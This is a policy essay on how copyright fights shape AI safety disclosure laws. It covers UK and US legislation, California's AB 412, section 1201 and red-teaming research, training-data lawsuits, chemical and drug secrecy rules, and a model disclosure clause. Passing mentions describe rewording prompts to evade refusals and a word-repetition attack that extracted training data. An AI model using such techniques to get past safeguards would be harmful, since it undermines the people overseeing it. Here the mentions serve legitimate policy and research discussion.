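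Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised the clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them run their own tests. The clause could apply to a foreign developer if, for example, a British energy company relied on its model. It reached its final parliamentary stages within weeks and did not have to wait for the copyright dispute to be resolved. The Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

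A security clause is still much narrower than the law Kyle had described. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and mandatory incident reporting. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, depends on companies' cooperation.

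On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His principles for Britain include transparency and independent verification, but Khan (2026) pointed out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that he hadn't committed to new laws.

A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a reason that did not involve copyright. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Smith cites some evidence of delays from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the US. But Britain had no frontier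 AI law during that time, so something else must explain its 7 percent.

Copyright was therefore a plausible reason for ministers to abandon the short bill in 2025, and it may have lengthened the delay. It does not explain why they still had no bill at the end of 2026, when their stated concern was access to American models. Linking copyright to other AI rules hasn't helped rightsholders either, since it hasn't produced a disclosure duty.

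### How a senator for Tennessee helped state safety laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version would instead have required states to suspend their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator for Tennessee, worried about children's safety online and about what this would do to her state's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects people from unauthorised AI imitations of their voices. The act protects a performer's identity, while copyright protects a song or a recording, but the music industry had campaigned for the act for similar reasons.

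On 29 June, Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, compromised on a five-year moratorium that would exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But even exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying it did not protect the people who needed those laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium.

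California's legislature was still considering SB 53 at the time, and New York's had passed the RAISE Act weeks earlier. Both deal with catastrophic risk, so neither would have qualified for the compromise's exemptions for children and performers. If Cruz had offered Blackburn wording she trusted, Tennessee might have kept its law protecting musicians while California and New York had to choose between federal money and their catastrophic-risk laws.

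The evidence that creators and children mattered to Blackburn is strong, because she said so and withdrew immediately before the vote. It is less clear that she changed the outcome, because several other Republican senators, many governors and most state attorneys general also disliked the moratorium. The vote margin doesn't show whether she was decisive, since even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Blackburn certainly affected how and when the moratorium failed, but it might have failed anyway.

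Later federal proposals to override state AI laws have treated children and creators differently. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a national law that would displace state AI rules but leave child-safety protections in place. His order included no such exemption for creators. In March 2026 the administration proposed a framework that would override state AI laws and described training on copyrighted works as lawful, leaving disputes to the courts, according to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions. It would have let states keep general laws protecting children. It also suggested a federal law to protect performers from unauthorised digital replicas.

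A federal replica law could give musicians what they want even if no state law survived. Senators like Blackburn would then no longer need to resist pre-emption on musicians' behalf, and supporters of state safety laws would lose an ally. Children's groups might still object, but an exemption for child safety would give them less reason to defend a law about weapons or runaway models.

### AB 412 and the list of works

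California's AB 412, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would go much further than the general summary that AB 2013 requires. It would make developers of generative AI document the registered copyrighted works they used for training and give copyright owners a way to ask about their own works.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has opposed the bill from the start. Mullin (2025), in *California's A.B. 412*, called it "an impossible standard". In a June 2026 EFF post that Techdirt republished, Mullin gave three reasons. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works for developers to check their data against. Some owners can register a work without letting the public see it, as software companies do with private code. A picture or poem on a web forum often carries no sign of who owns it.

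EFF also argues that compliance costs would hit small developers hardest. The bill covers anyone who makes a generative model available to Californians, including hobbyists who modify someone else's model. Recent amendments exempted universities and government bodies but not most other non-commercial projects. Large companies can hire staff to comply, so EFF thinks the bill would entrench the companies it was meant to restrain.

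Supporters of training-data disclosure want to give creative workers some leverage against AI developers. They argue that an illustrator doesn't have access to the training data, which the developer holds. EFF answers that rightsholders are already suing without difficulty. That is true of newspapers and record labels, but an individual artist can seldom afford a lawsuit just to find out whether she has a case.

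The impossibility argument is strongest against requiring developers to compile a complete list in advance. It is weaker when a copyright owner asks about a particular work and supplies a copy, because the developer can search for that copy. OpenAI proposed a similar search of its chat logs in the New York Times case. But images are harder to match than text, and a hobbyist who modified a downloaded model may never have had the training data.

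AB 412 stalled in July 2025 and was back before a state Senate committee in June 2026. It would lapse unless it passed by 31 August, the end of the two-year session. There is little sign that AB 412 held up safety legislation. In summer 2025, Bauer-Kahan's own committee was trying to strengthen SB 53 with an audit duty, and SB 53 passed that September.

A list of registered works would also have limited value for safety. An evaluator looking for virology papers would find only those registered with the Copyright Office, and scientists rarely register their papers.

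### When copyright law applies to testing itself

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids people to bypass a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote it in 1998 with pirated films and software in mind. People who test AI models worry that they could break this law, because a model runs on copyrighted software and testers often try to get past its controls.

Suppose a researcher is checking whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. Her repeated questions trigger an automatic limit and the company suspends her account, so she opens another one. She has probably broken the company's terms of service. It is unclear whether she has also bypassed a digital lock. If she has, the copyright owner could sue her.

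Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An exemption already protected good-faith research into security flaws, but not research into bias or other harmful outputs. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to cover that work. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the idea, while copyright-industry groups opposed it.

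The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The main reason was that an exemption would not remove the obstacles the researchers had shown. Companies could suspend researchers' accounts or limit their queries because they controlled their own services, and an exemption would not change that. The Register also thought the record did not establish that common techniques, such as rewording a prompt to get around a refusal, violated section 1201. She accepted that the research was valuable and suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to help.

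Rightsholders' groups got the result they wanted when the exemption was refused, but this does not show that they blocked AI safety research. The stated reason for the refusal did not depend on any harm to copyright, and much of the research may be lawful without an exemption. The refusal left that legal uncertainty in place, so a cautious university lawyer may still tell a researcher not to take the risk.

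A Copyright Office exemption also wouldn't have stopped a company from banning a researcher. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed a more direct remedy, asking developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Researchers can also ask the Copyright Office again for an exemption, as the next set is due in October 2027.

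### The price of naming a source

Copyright also affects disclosure when no legislator is involved, because developers fear lawsuits. *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much money can be at stake.

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

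US law allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 works that the case eventually covered, the possible range was enormous:

482,460 × $750 ≈ $362 million

482,460 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to settle a copyright lawsuit. The liability came from where it had obtained its copies, which is one of the main things a training-data summary is supposed to describe. The penalties for a vague summary are smaller, since a fine of 3 percent of turnover under the EU AI Act would reach $1.5 billion only for a company with a turnover of at least $50 billion.

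Withholding information can make a lawsuit against a developer less likely or the complaint harder to draft, but it does not protect the developer once a case is under way. The court process gave the authors suing Anthropic internal evidence that the company had never published. The settlement also produced the kind of list that rightsholders have failed to get from legislators, a searchable database of titles that authors needed to find out whether they could claim.

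In February 2023, Meta named Books3, a collection that turned out to consist of pirated books, in its paper on the first Llama model. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and another author sued Meta in July and quoted the paper in their complaint. In its Llama 2 paper, published later that month, Meta referred only to a new mix of publicly available data.

Anthropic has become less specific too. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gave the proportions of the training data, including 32 percent from "internet books". Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 gives no such breakdown.

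Lawsuits can't fully explain why AI companies are vague about their training data. OpenAI stopped describing its data with GPT-4, before authors began suing it. Anthropic had no commercial product in 2021, so it had less to hide from rivals. Meta must have written most of the Llama 2 paper before authors sued the company, although it could have foreseen the risk. Litigation risk is a likely cause, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the vagueness comes from lawsuits and how much from competition.

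### Does the silence spread to safety information?

In its letters on SB 53, the industry complained about trade secrets, security and the burden of compliance, not copyright. If fear of copyright suits made companies secretive about safety in general, they should have raised it there. A rightsholder would learn little from a company's threshold for biological risk or its plan for protecting model weights, so a copyright lawyer has little reason to object to publishing them.

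The risk is greater where a rightsholder and a safety evaluator want the same information. For example, a developer that wants to show it removed dangerous biology papers may have to reveal which journals it had collected. It may also have to let someone search the training data to show that a model had not seen the answers to a safety test.

Copyright disputes also give developers a clear incentive not to publish how often their models reproduce training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that they could make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a word forever. Measuring how often this happens helps a developer assess privacy risks, but publishing the figure also gives authors evidence that the model can copy their books. Nobody has shown that a company withheld such a result for that reason.

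A company can have less reason to hide a practice once a court declares it lawful. A year after Judge Alsup approved the scanning of purchased books, Anthropic stated in its EU summary that it had acquired physical texts for training. The EU form includes a question about sources, so Anthropic might have disclosed this without the ruling. But the ruling made disclosure much safer, at least in the United States.

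## Which drafting choices keep a safety duty effective under this pressure?

Safety laws in other industries faced the same pressures decades before AI laws did. US chemical companies have been sending safety information to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since the 1970s, and claiming secrecy for much of it. In 2016, Congress rewrote the rules on those claims, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began ruling on drug companies' proposals to redact clinical trial reports. Both agencies have published figures on how many claims they accepted, but AI regulators have no comparable record.

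### How secrecy spread under the 1976 chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before manufacturing a new chemical and to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk. Companies could claim secrecy for business information but not for health and safety studies, with narrow exceptions.

Companies claimed secrecy for those studies anyway. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarised a 1992 report on the problem, which outside researchers had written for EPA using its internal records. (Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that wanted stricter rules.) According to the report, more than 20 percent of health and safety studies carried a secrecy claim. So did 48 percent of substantial-risk notices in 1990, up from between 15 and 18 percent in the mid-1980s.

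Often a company could claim confidentiality just by ticking a box, and it faced no penalty for a false claim. To overturn a claim, EPA had to ask for the company's reasons, review them, seek the company's consent to release the information, persuade the agency's own lawyers to issue a denial, and then wait 30 days in case the company sued.

Until 1982, EPA required companies that claimed secrecy for a new chemical to justify the claim at the same time. About 70 percent of notices in that period claimed that the chemical's identity was secret. After EPA dropped the requirement, the share rose to 92 percent by 1990. Companies were also learning that EPA rarely challenged secrecy claims, so the policy change may not explain the whole increase.

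In 1990, EPA challenged a group of confidentiality claims over health and safety data, and every company withdrew or narrowed its claim. One company had concealed its own name and the chemical's because its study had found a "highly unusual" health effect. It wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern", so it was protecting its reputation rather than a trade secret.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that EPA challenged only about 14 confidentiality claims a year. Companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims, but EPA had picked those that looked most doubtful, so the withdrawals don't show that most claims were bad. In 2013, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* noted that nobody knew how many claims were justified, because EPA still did not routinely challenge them. According to *TSCA §14-Protection of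 Confidential Information*, EPA had proposed in 1994 to make companies justify claims in advance and to let old claims lapse, but industry strongly opposed the plan and the agency never finalised it.

By contrast, companies rarely claimed trade secrecy under another federal programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, which collects their reports of the toxic chemicals they release. In 1988, they filed more than 70,000 forms and made 23 trade-secret claims, a rate of 0.03 percent. They had to justify each claim immediately and have a senior official certify it, and they risked penalties if it was false. They could claim secrecy for only a few items, and the public could see which items were missing. Companies may have had less to hide because the inventory covers listed chemicals, but that can hardly explain the entire difference between the two programmes.

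### What Congress required in 2016

The reformed law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2613*, changed who has to act first:

- **Reasons.** A company must justify most claims when it submits the information. An official must certify that the justification is true.
- **Review.** EPA has 90 days to rule. It must review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims.
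- **Expiry.** Claims that need justification lapse after ten years. A company can renew them any number of times, but must justify each renewal.
- **Health and safety studies.** These remain unprotected, except for parts that reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture.
- **Override.** EPA must disclose even a valid secret if this is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

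Companies don't have to justify secrecy claims for seven kinds of information, including manufacturing processes, customers' names and production volumes, and those claims don't expire. A claim also stays in force if EPA misses its deadline.

### What EPA's reviews have found

EPA was lenient at first. Denison's *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency* examined the first 667 decisions on confidentiality claims that EPA published, in December 2019. EPA had approved 91 percent of the claims in full and 6 percent in part, and it used the same sentence to explain 608 of the approvals. An eight-page safety data sheet appeared in the public file as one blank page. In at least 23 substantial-risk notices, EPA had let companies hide the name of the chemical.

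Later decisions were much stricter. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received up to 1 April 2025:

| Decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 6,483 | 61% |
| Approved in part | 1,168 | 11% |
| Denied | 3,042 | 28% |
| Total | 10,693 | 100% |

Companies lost at least part of their claim in about four out of ten cases. EPA changed how it counted cases in 2021, so the early and later rates aren't strictly comparable. A denial also doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may not have noticed that the information was already public.

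EPA's totals imply that about 7,500 cases were still undecided in April 2025, despite the 90-day deadline. In an earlier version of the table, EPA reported a backlog of 5,862 in July 2024 and 7,121 three months later, and attributed the rise mainly to a periodic reporting round.

The first ten-year claims began to expire on 22 June 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) confirms that the process has started and that EPA is posting lists of the affected claims. It isn't yet known how many companies will renew or how many renewals EPA will refuse.

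### Europe's clinical reports

Drug companies give the European Medicines Agency (EMA) detailed trial reports when they apply to sell a medicine in the EU. The agency stopped treating trial data as commercially confidential after decisions by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU*. EMA began publishing the reports in October 2016. A company may propose redactions, but it must justify each one, and EMA decides whether to accept them.

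EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year, when companies proposed 454 redactions on commercial grounds and EMA accepted 24 percent. Of the 1.3 million pages published, 134 had commercial redactions. EMA most often refused redactions because the justification was weak (216 instances) or the information was already public (172). The secrets it accepted included details of laboratory methods and plans for future products. Similarly, when EMA published data for 46 Covid-19 applications, companies claimed commercial secrets in seven, and EMA accepted some of those claims in three (EMA's *Transparency on Clinical Data*).

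These figures don't include secrets that companies never wrote down. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports advice from a senior official at the drug company Janssen that the safest way to protect a secret is to leave it out of the report. AI developers can also leave secrets out by writing vaguely.

The policy also depended on EMA having enough staff. The agency missed its 60-day publication target from the start, and suspended the policy in 2018 while preparing to leave London because of Brexit. It later relaunched the policy with a deadline of 120 days after its scientific committee's opinion and a ban on redacting whole paragraphs or pages, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data*. The European drug industry association, EFPIA, had suggested that EMA check redactions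 only when someone requested the document. That would have resembled the old American system, in which most secrecy claims stood because nobody examined them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug company needs the EMA's approval before it can sell a medicine, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. Neither California nor the EU requires a licence to release a general-purpose AI model, so an AI regulator has to rely on fines and lawsuits. These come later, and a rich company may be willing to risk them.

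Safety tests for AI are also less settled than those for chemicals. Toxicologists can repeat a study years later and expect the chemical to behave in much the same way, whereas AI developers often invent their own tests. AI test results may be more dangerous to publish, too, because knowing which model is best at designing a virus might help a criminal, while knowing that a solvent damages the liver rarely does.

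Ten years is too long for a secrecy claim about AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra the following year, so a ten-year claim could outlast many generations of models.

The job is easier than EPA's, which involved 25,000 cases in less than nine years, because only a small number of companies build frontier models. A modest office could review every claim they make if it could hire people who understand those claims.

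### Eight choices compared

The table gives a law that uses each drafting choice and how far the evidence supports it.

| Choice | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety purpose, with copyright in a separate law | California's SB 53 and AB 2013 | Weak |
| Minimum list that nobody may redact | US chemicals law | Mixed; companies ignored it when EPA didn't check |
| Tiered disclosure | US chemicals law, EU code of practice | Some, from one American state |
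| Reasons and an expiry date for secrecy claims | Toxics Release Inventory, 2016 chemicals reform | Fairly strong for reasons; none yet for expiry |
| Neutral body that rules on claims | EMA's publication policy | Strong while the body has enough staff |
| Confidentiality duties on recipients | US chemicals law, EU AI Act | Little on leaks; some on overcaution |
| Audit access fixed in statute | EU AI Act, US chemicals law | Little for AI |
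| Template, published reasons and a review date | EMA's forms, EU training-data summary | Mixed |

### Purpose and a fixed minimum

Regulators use a law's stated purpose to fill gaps in it. The recital behind the EU's training-data summary named only copyright holders. If the article itself had said that the summary should help outsiders assess dangerous capabilities, a safety evaluator would have had a better argument for more detail.

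If copyright is handled in a separate law, a dispute over either copyright or safety need not delay the other. California passed its AI safety bill, SB 53, in the same year that its copyright bill, AB 412, stalled. This is weak evidence, because the bills had different opponents and imposed different costs. Rightsholders may also object that a separate copyright bill is easier to abandon.

A safety purpose can also narrow a duty. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a rule that defines a health and safety study by its bearing on a chemical's effects. The definition leaves out the names of the company and any laboratory it owns, though readers may well want to know that a company tested its own product. A law about AI risk could leave the same fact undisclosed unless it explicitly covers the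 tester's identity.

A minimum list names the items that a developer must publish whatever else it withholds, which settles such questions in advance. The chemicals law included one in 1976, in its rule on health and safety studies, but EPA seldom enforced it. That law says its secrecy rules do not prohibit the release of these studies, and the D.C. Circuit held that EPA may publish non-confidential information but doesn't always have to. An AI law should therefore say that developers "shall publish" the listed items.

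Developers can reasonably object that legislators can't foresee every dangerous detail, so the list should contain results and conclusions, not methods. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) similarly argues that a company can publish the error rates of a system that scores loan or job applicants without exposing trade secrets or helping applicants cheat. If the errors fall unevenly on different groups, the law should presume that the company must disclose more, unless the company shows otherwise.

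### Who sees what, and who must keep it secret

The chemicals law gives different readers different access to secret information. A state government can obtain it to enforce its own laws if the state can protect that information. A doctor treating an exposed patient can learn the chemical's identity after signing a confidentiality agreement, or before signing in an emergency. A congressional committee can get everything EPA holds by asking in writing. Under a similar British law, Liam Byrne's committee could have obtained METR's unredacted report on Anthropic if a regulator had a copy.

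GAO described a study in which Illinois officials used confidential chemical data to identify highly toxic substances for emergency plans, and found possible violations of state law. But other states seldom asked for such data. Tiered access also makes it easier for legislators to move information out of public view, as California's did with risk assessments of internal use. A drafter can limit this by settling what the public receives before deciding what else officials may see.

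A developer can safely show its secrets to officials and auditors only if the law requires them to keep those secrets confidential. That duty removes the developer's need for an exemption from reporting. Under the chemicals law, anyone with authorised access who deliberately leaks a secret can go to prison for up to a year. Chemical companies told GAO that they would accept sharing with states on these terms. But punishment can't undo a leak, so the most valuable secrets, such as model weights, are better examined on the company's own computers.

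Officials can also become too cautious when the law penalises only wrongful disclosure. EPA staff could be prosecuted for releasing too much information, but companies faced no penalty for excessive secrecy claims. According to Denison, the 1992 report found that this imbalance had helped create a culture of secrecy. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2010) called the agency's procedures "predisposed to protect industry information". An AI law could penalise false secrecy claims and protect officials who release information in good faith.

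### Reasons, expiry dates and a neutral judge

Requiring companies to give reasons for confidentiality claims discourages weak claims and gives reviewers something to assess. It also takes companies time, which is partly why Congress exempted routine business information. But exemptions can cover a great deal. EPA screened out 4,006 cases because every claim in them was exempt.

When confidentiality claims expire by default, the company has to show that an old secret still needs protection. Under EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the agency gives at least 60 days' notice, and the company must apply for an extension at least 30 days before the claim expires. If it doesn't, EPA may publish the information without further notice. For a chemical's identity, the ten-year term runs from the first approved claim, and later submissions don't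 restart it. AI law would need the same rule, or a developer could extend its secrecy by releasing a slightly modified model.

Chemical companies told GAO in 2005 that they did not object in principle to renewing confidentiality claims after five years or more. Two years would be more sensible for most information about AI tests. The law should state the limit from the start, because under *Monsanto* a broken promise of secrecy could entitle companies to compensation.

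A backlog of undecided claims can make both rules ineffective. Legislators could reverse the default so that a claim lapses if the regulator doesn't decide in time, but then a company could lose a real secret because an official was slow. It would be fairer to reject only claims submitted without reasons, and to charge a fee for the rest to pay for reviewers. The 1992 report suggested a fee for another reason, to discourage unnecessary claims.

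Whoever reviews a secrecy claim should not benefit from the outcome. EMA is the best example of such a reviewer, and the EU's Court of Justice requires something similar when companies use trade secrecy to avoid explaining a credit decision. A regulator may not understand which details would help a competitor, so companies need a chance to explain and to appeal. The chemicals law gives them at least 30 days to sue before EPA releases most information it has decided not to protect. The public also needs a way to challenge secrecy claims that the regulator has approved. Under the chemicals law, a public-records request obliges EPA to review the claim.

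### Audit access and standard forms

If a statute gives auditors a right of access, the company no longer decides whether to admit them. American chemical companies break the law if they refuse EPA an authorised inspection or access to required records, and the EU AI Act gives the Commission power to test general-purpose models. A statute covering outside auditors would also have to specify what they may see and who controls the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Each conclusion would lapse when the conditions it relied on changed, such as after a major model update.

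California's legislators accepted that there were too few qualified auditors when they proposed to wait until 2030 to require audits. Legislators could require audits earlier for the few largest developers and add other developers as the auditing profession grows. Access rights also need people to use them. EPA's Inspector General found that the agency's resources did not match its monitoring and oversight workload.

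A standard form makes omissions easier to see. EMA sent back 14 of the first 54 packages of documents because they failed its initial checks, usually over simple problems such as file names. EPA gives each secret chemical a code so that readers can connect documents about it without knowing its name. It also publishes the date each secrecy claim expires. An AI regulator could keep a similar register showing who had withheld what kind of information, why, and until when.

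Forms can also produce meaningless answers, as EPA's 608 identical explanations show. A review date lets officials fix questions that companies have learned to evade, but it also gives lobbyists another chance to remove them. The old form should therefore stay in force until a new one replaces it, and the regulator should publish compliance figures before the review begins.

### A worked clause

Suppose a legislature starts with one sentence:

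> (1) A large frontier developer shall publish the results of every dangerous-capability test it ran on a model by the day it releases the model.

In the earlier example, a company adds safeguards once beginners using its model can complete 30 percent of the steps in a virus exercise. In its latest test, twelve beginners completed 35 percent on average.

**Trade secrets.** The company says the prompts and software it used to get the best performance from the model are valuable, and asks to withhold the whole test. The prompts may be a trade secret, but the score isn't much use to a competitor. The legislature adds:

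> (2) For each test, the developer shall publish the capability tested, the numerical result, any threshold for adding safeguards, whether safeguards were active, and who ran the test. The developer may not withhold these items as trade secrets.
>
> (3) The developer may withhold other details as trade secrets if it gives the regulator the full text and its reasons by the day of publication. The regulator shall rule within 60 days. An approved claim lapses after two years unless the developer justifies it again.

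Readers now learn that the model scored 35 percent against a threshold of 30. Rivals don't see the prompts.

**Privacy.** The company points out that its records contain the participants' names, jobs and individual scores. One was the only retired nurse in a small town. EMA has the same problem with patients, and deals with it by having companies anonymise reports and explain how they did so. The legislature adds:

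> (4) The developer shall remove information that identifies a participant or user, but shall publish the number of people tested and their combined result.

**Copyright.** A publishers' association offers to support the bill if developers also have to list every copyrighted book used for training. The list would not help anyone interpret the virus test, and it would give the company's copyright lawyers a reason to fight the clause. But one fact about training data does matter here, namely whether the model had already seen the answers. The legislature leaves the list for a separate bill and adds:

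> (5) The developer shall state whether it checked the training data for the test's questions and answers, and what it found. This section does not limit any duty under copyright law.

**Security.** The company now objects that publishing a score of 35 percent would tell terrorists which model to use. This is a more serious objection than the others, because it applies to the minimum list itself. The legislature lets the regulator, not the company, make an exception:

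> (6) If an item in subsection (2) would seriously help an attacker, the regulator may allow a general statement in its place for up to 90 days. The developer shall apply at least 30 days before release and shall disclose that it has received permission. The regulator shall publish its reasons for any renewal, in as much detail as security allows.

The company could announce that the model had crossed its biological threshold and that the exact score would follow. If even that were too dangerous, it could say only that the regulator had delayed one result. The regulator should then also consider whether the company ought to release the model at all, which can't be settled through a disclosure clause.

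The clause still has a large gap, because a company can avoid publishing a bad result by not running the test. To close it, the legislature would need to add a list of required tests, which the regulator could update. The clause might also face a free-speech challenge in the United States, although most of it requires only factual disclosures.

### When a narrower duty is better

Removing part of a disclosure rule sometimes improves it. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit struck down the part of an EPA rule that required importers and other customers to claim secrecy for a chemical's identity, even if they knew the chemical only by a code number. If a customer failed to make the claim, the manufacturer could lose a secret it had properly protected. Similarly, an AI disclosure rule should not let a small company that builds an app on someone else's model give away the developer's secrets by filling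 in a form incorrectly.

Secrecy can also protect the incentive to invent. Duvall and Franz argued in 2012 that revealing the chemicals in a product could discourage innovation, including in greener chemicals, and that small businesses had especially valuable formulas to lose. Their argument and examples come from the industry side, but the mechanism is plausible. US pesticide law (*7 USC 136h*) strikes a reasonable balance by keeping manufacturing processes out of published safety data unless the regulator finds that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.

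A narrow duty is also often easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a company published five listed facts about each test much more easily than it can decide whether a hundred-page report was "sufficiently detailed". Few people will read a report that long.

Narrowing a disclosure goes too far when it removes information readers need to judge the risk. Readers can understand the virus test's main finding without the prompts, but they need the score, the threshold and the state of the safeguards.

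### Gaining votes without losing the duty

Safety advocates rarely have enough votes on their own. Copyright owners, unions and privacy groups can bring votes, publicity and experienced lobbyists, and some will defend a disclosure law long after it passes. AB 2013 had such supporters, and Blackburn's concern for musicians and children helped defeat the federal moratorium on state AI laws.

Each new demand can also bring new opponents. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a pure safety bill has a 40 percent chance of passing. Adding a copyright duty raises the chance to 60 percent, but the negotiations weaken the safety provisions. If the weaker version achieves 80 percent of the original benefit, the bargain is worthwhile:

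0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, compared with 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

If the bill keeps only half its safety value under the deal, the expected benefit falls to 0.30. With these odds, the sponsors should accept the deal only if the bill keeps more than two-thirds of that value. The numbers are invented, and real sponsors would have to guess theirs. The calculation also ignores that a defeated bill can return the following year, and that a weak law may persuade legislators that they have dealt with the problem.

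The provisions that allies want in a safety bill matter as much as the votes they bring. Whistleblower protection helps both unions and safety researchers, and a record of where training data came from can help both authors and evaluators. A searchable list of copyrighted works mostly helps authors, and it gives developers a new reason to oppose the bill. The British government's plan for one comprehensive bill produced neither a copyright duty nor a safety law.

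If sponsors need rightsholders' support, they can put the copyright duty in its own part of the bill, with its own purpose, form and enforcement. They can also add a severability clause, an instruction for courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Opponents could still delay the whole bill, but if it passed, a ruling against the copyright duty would be less likely to invalidate the safety duty too.
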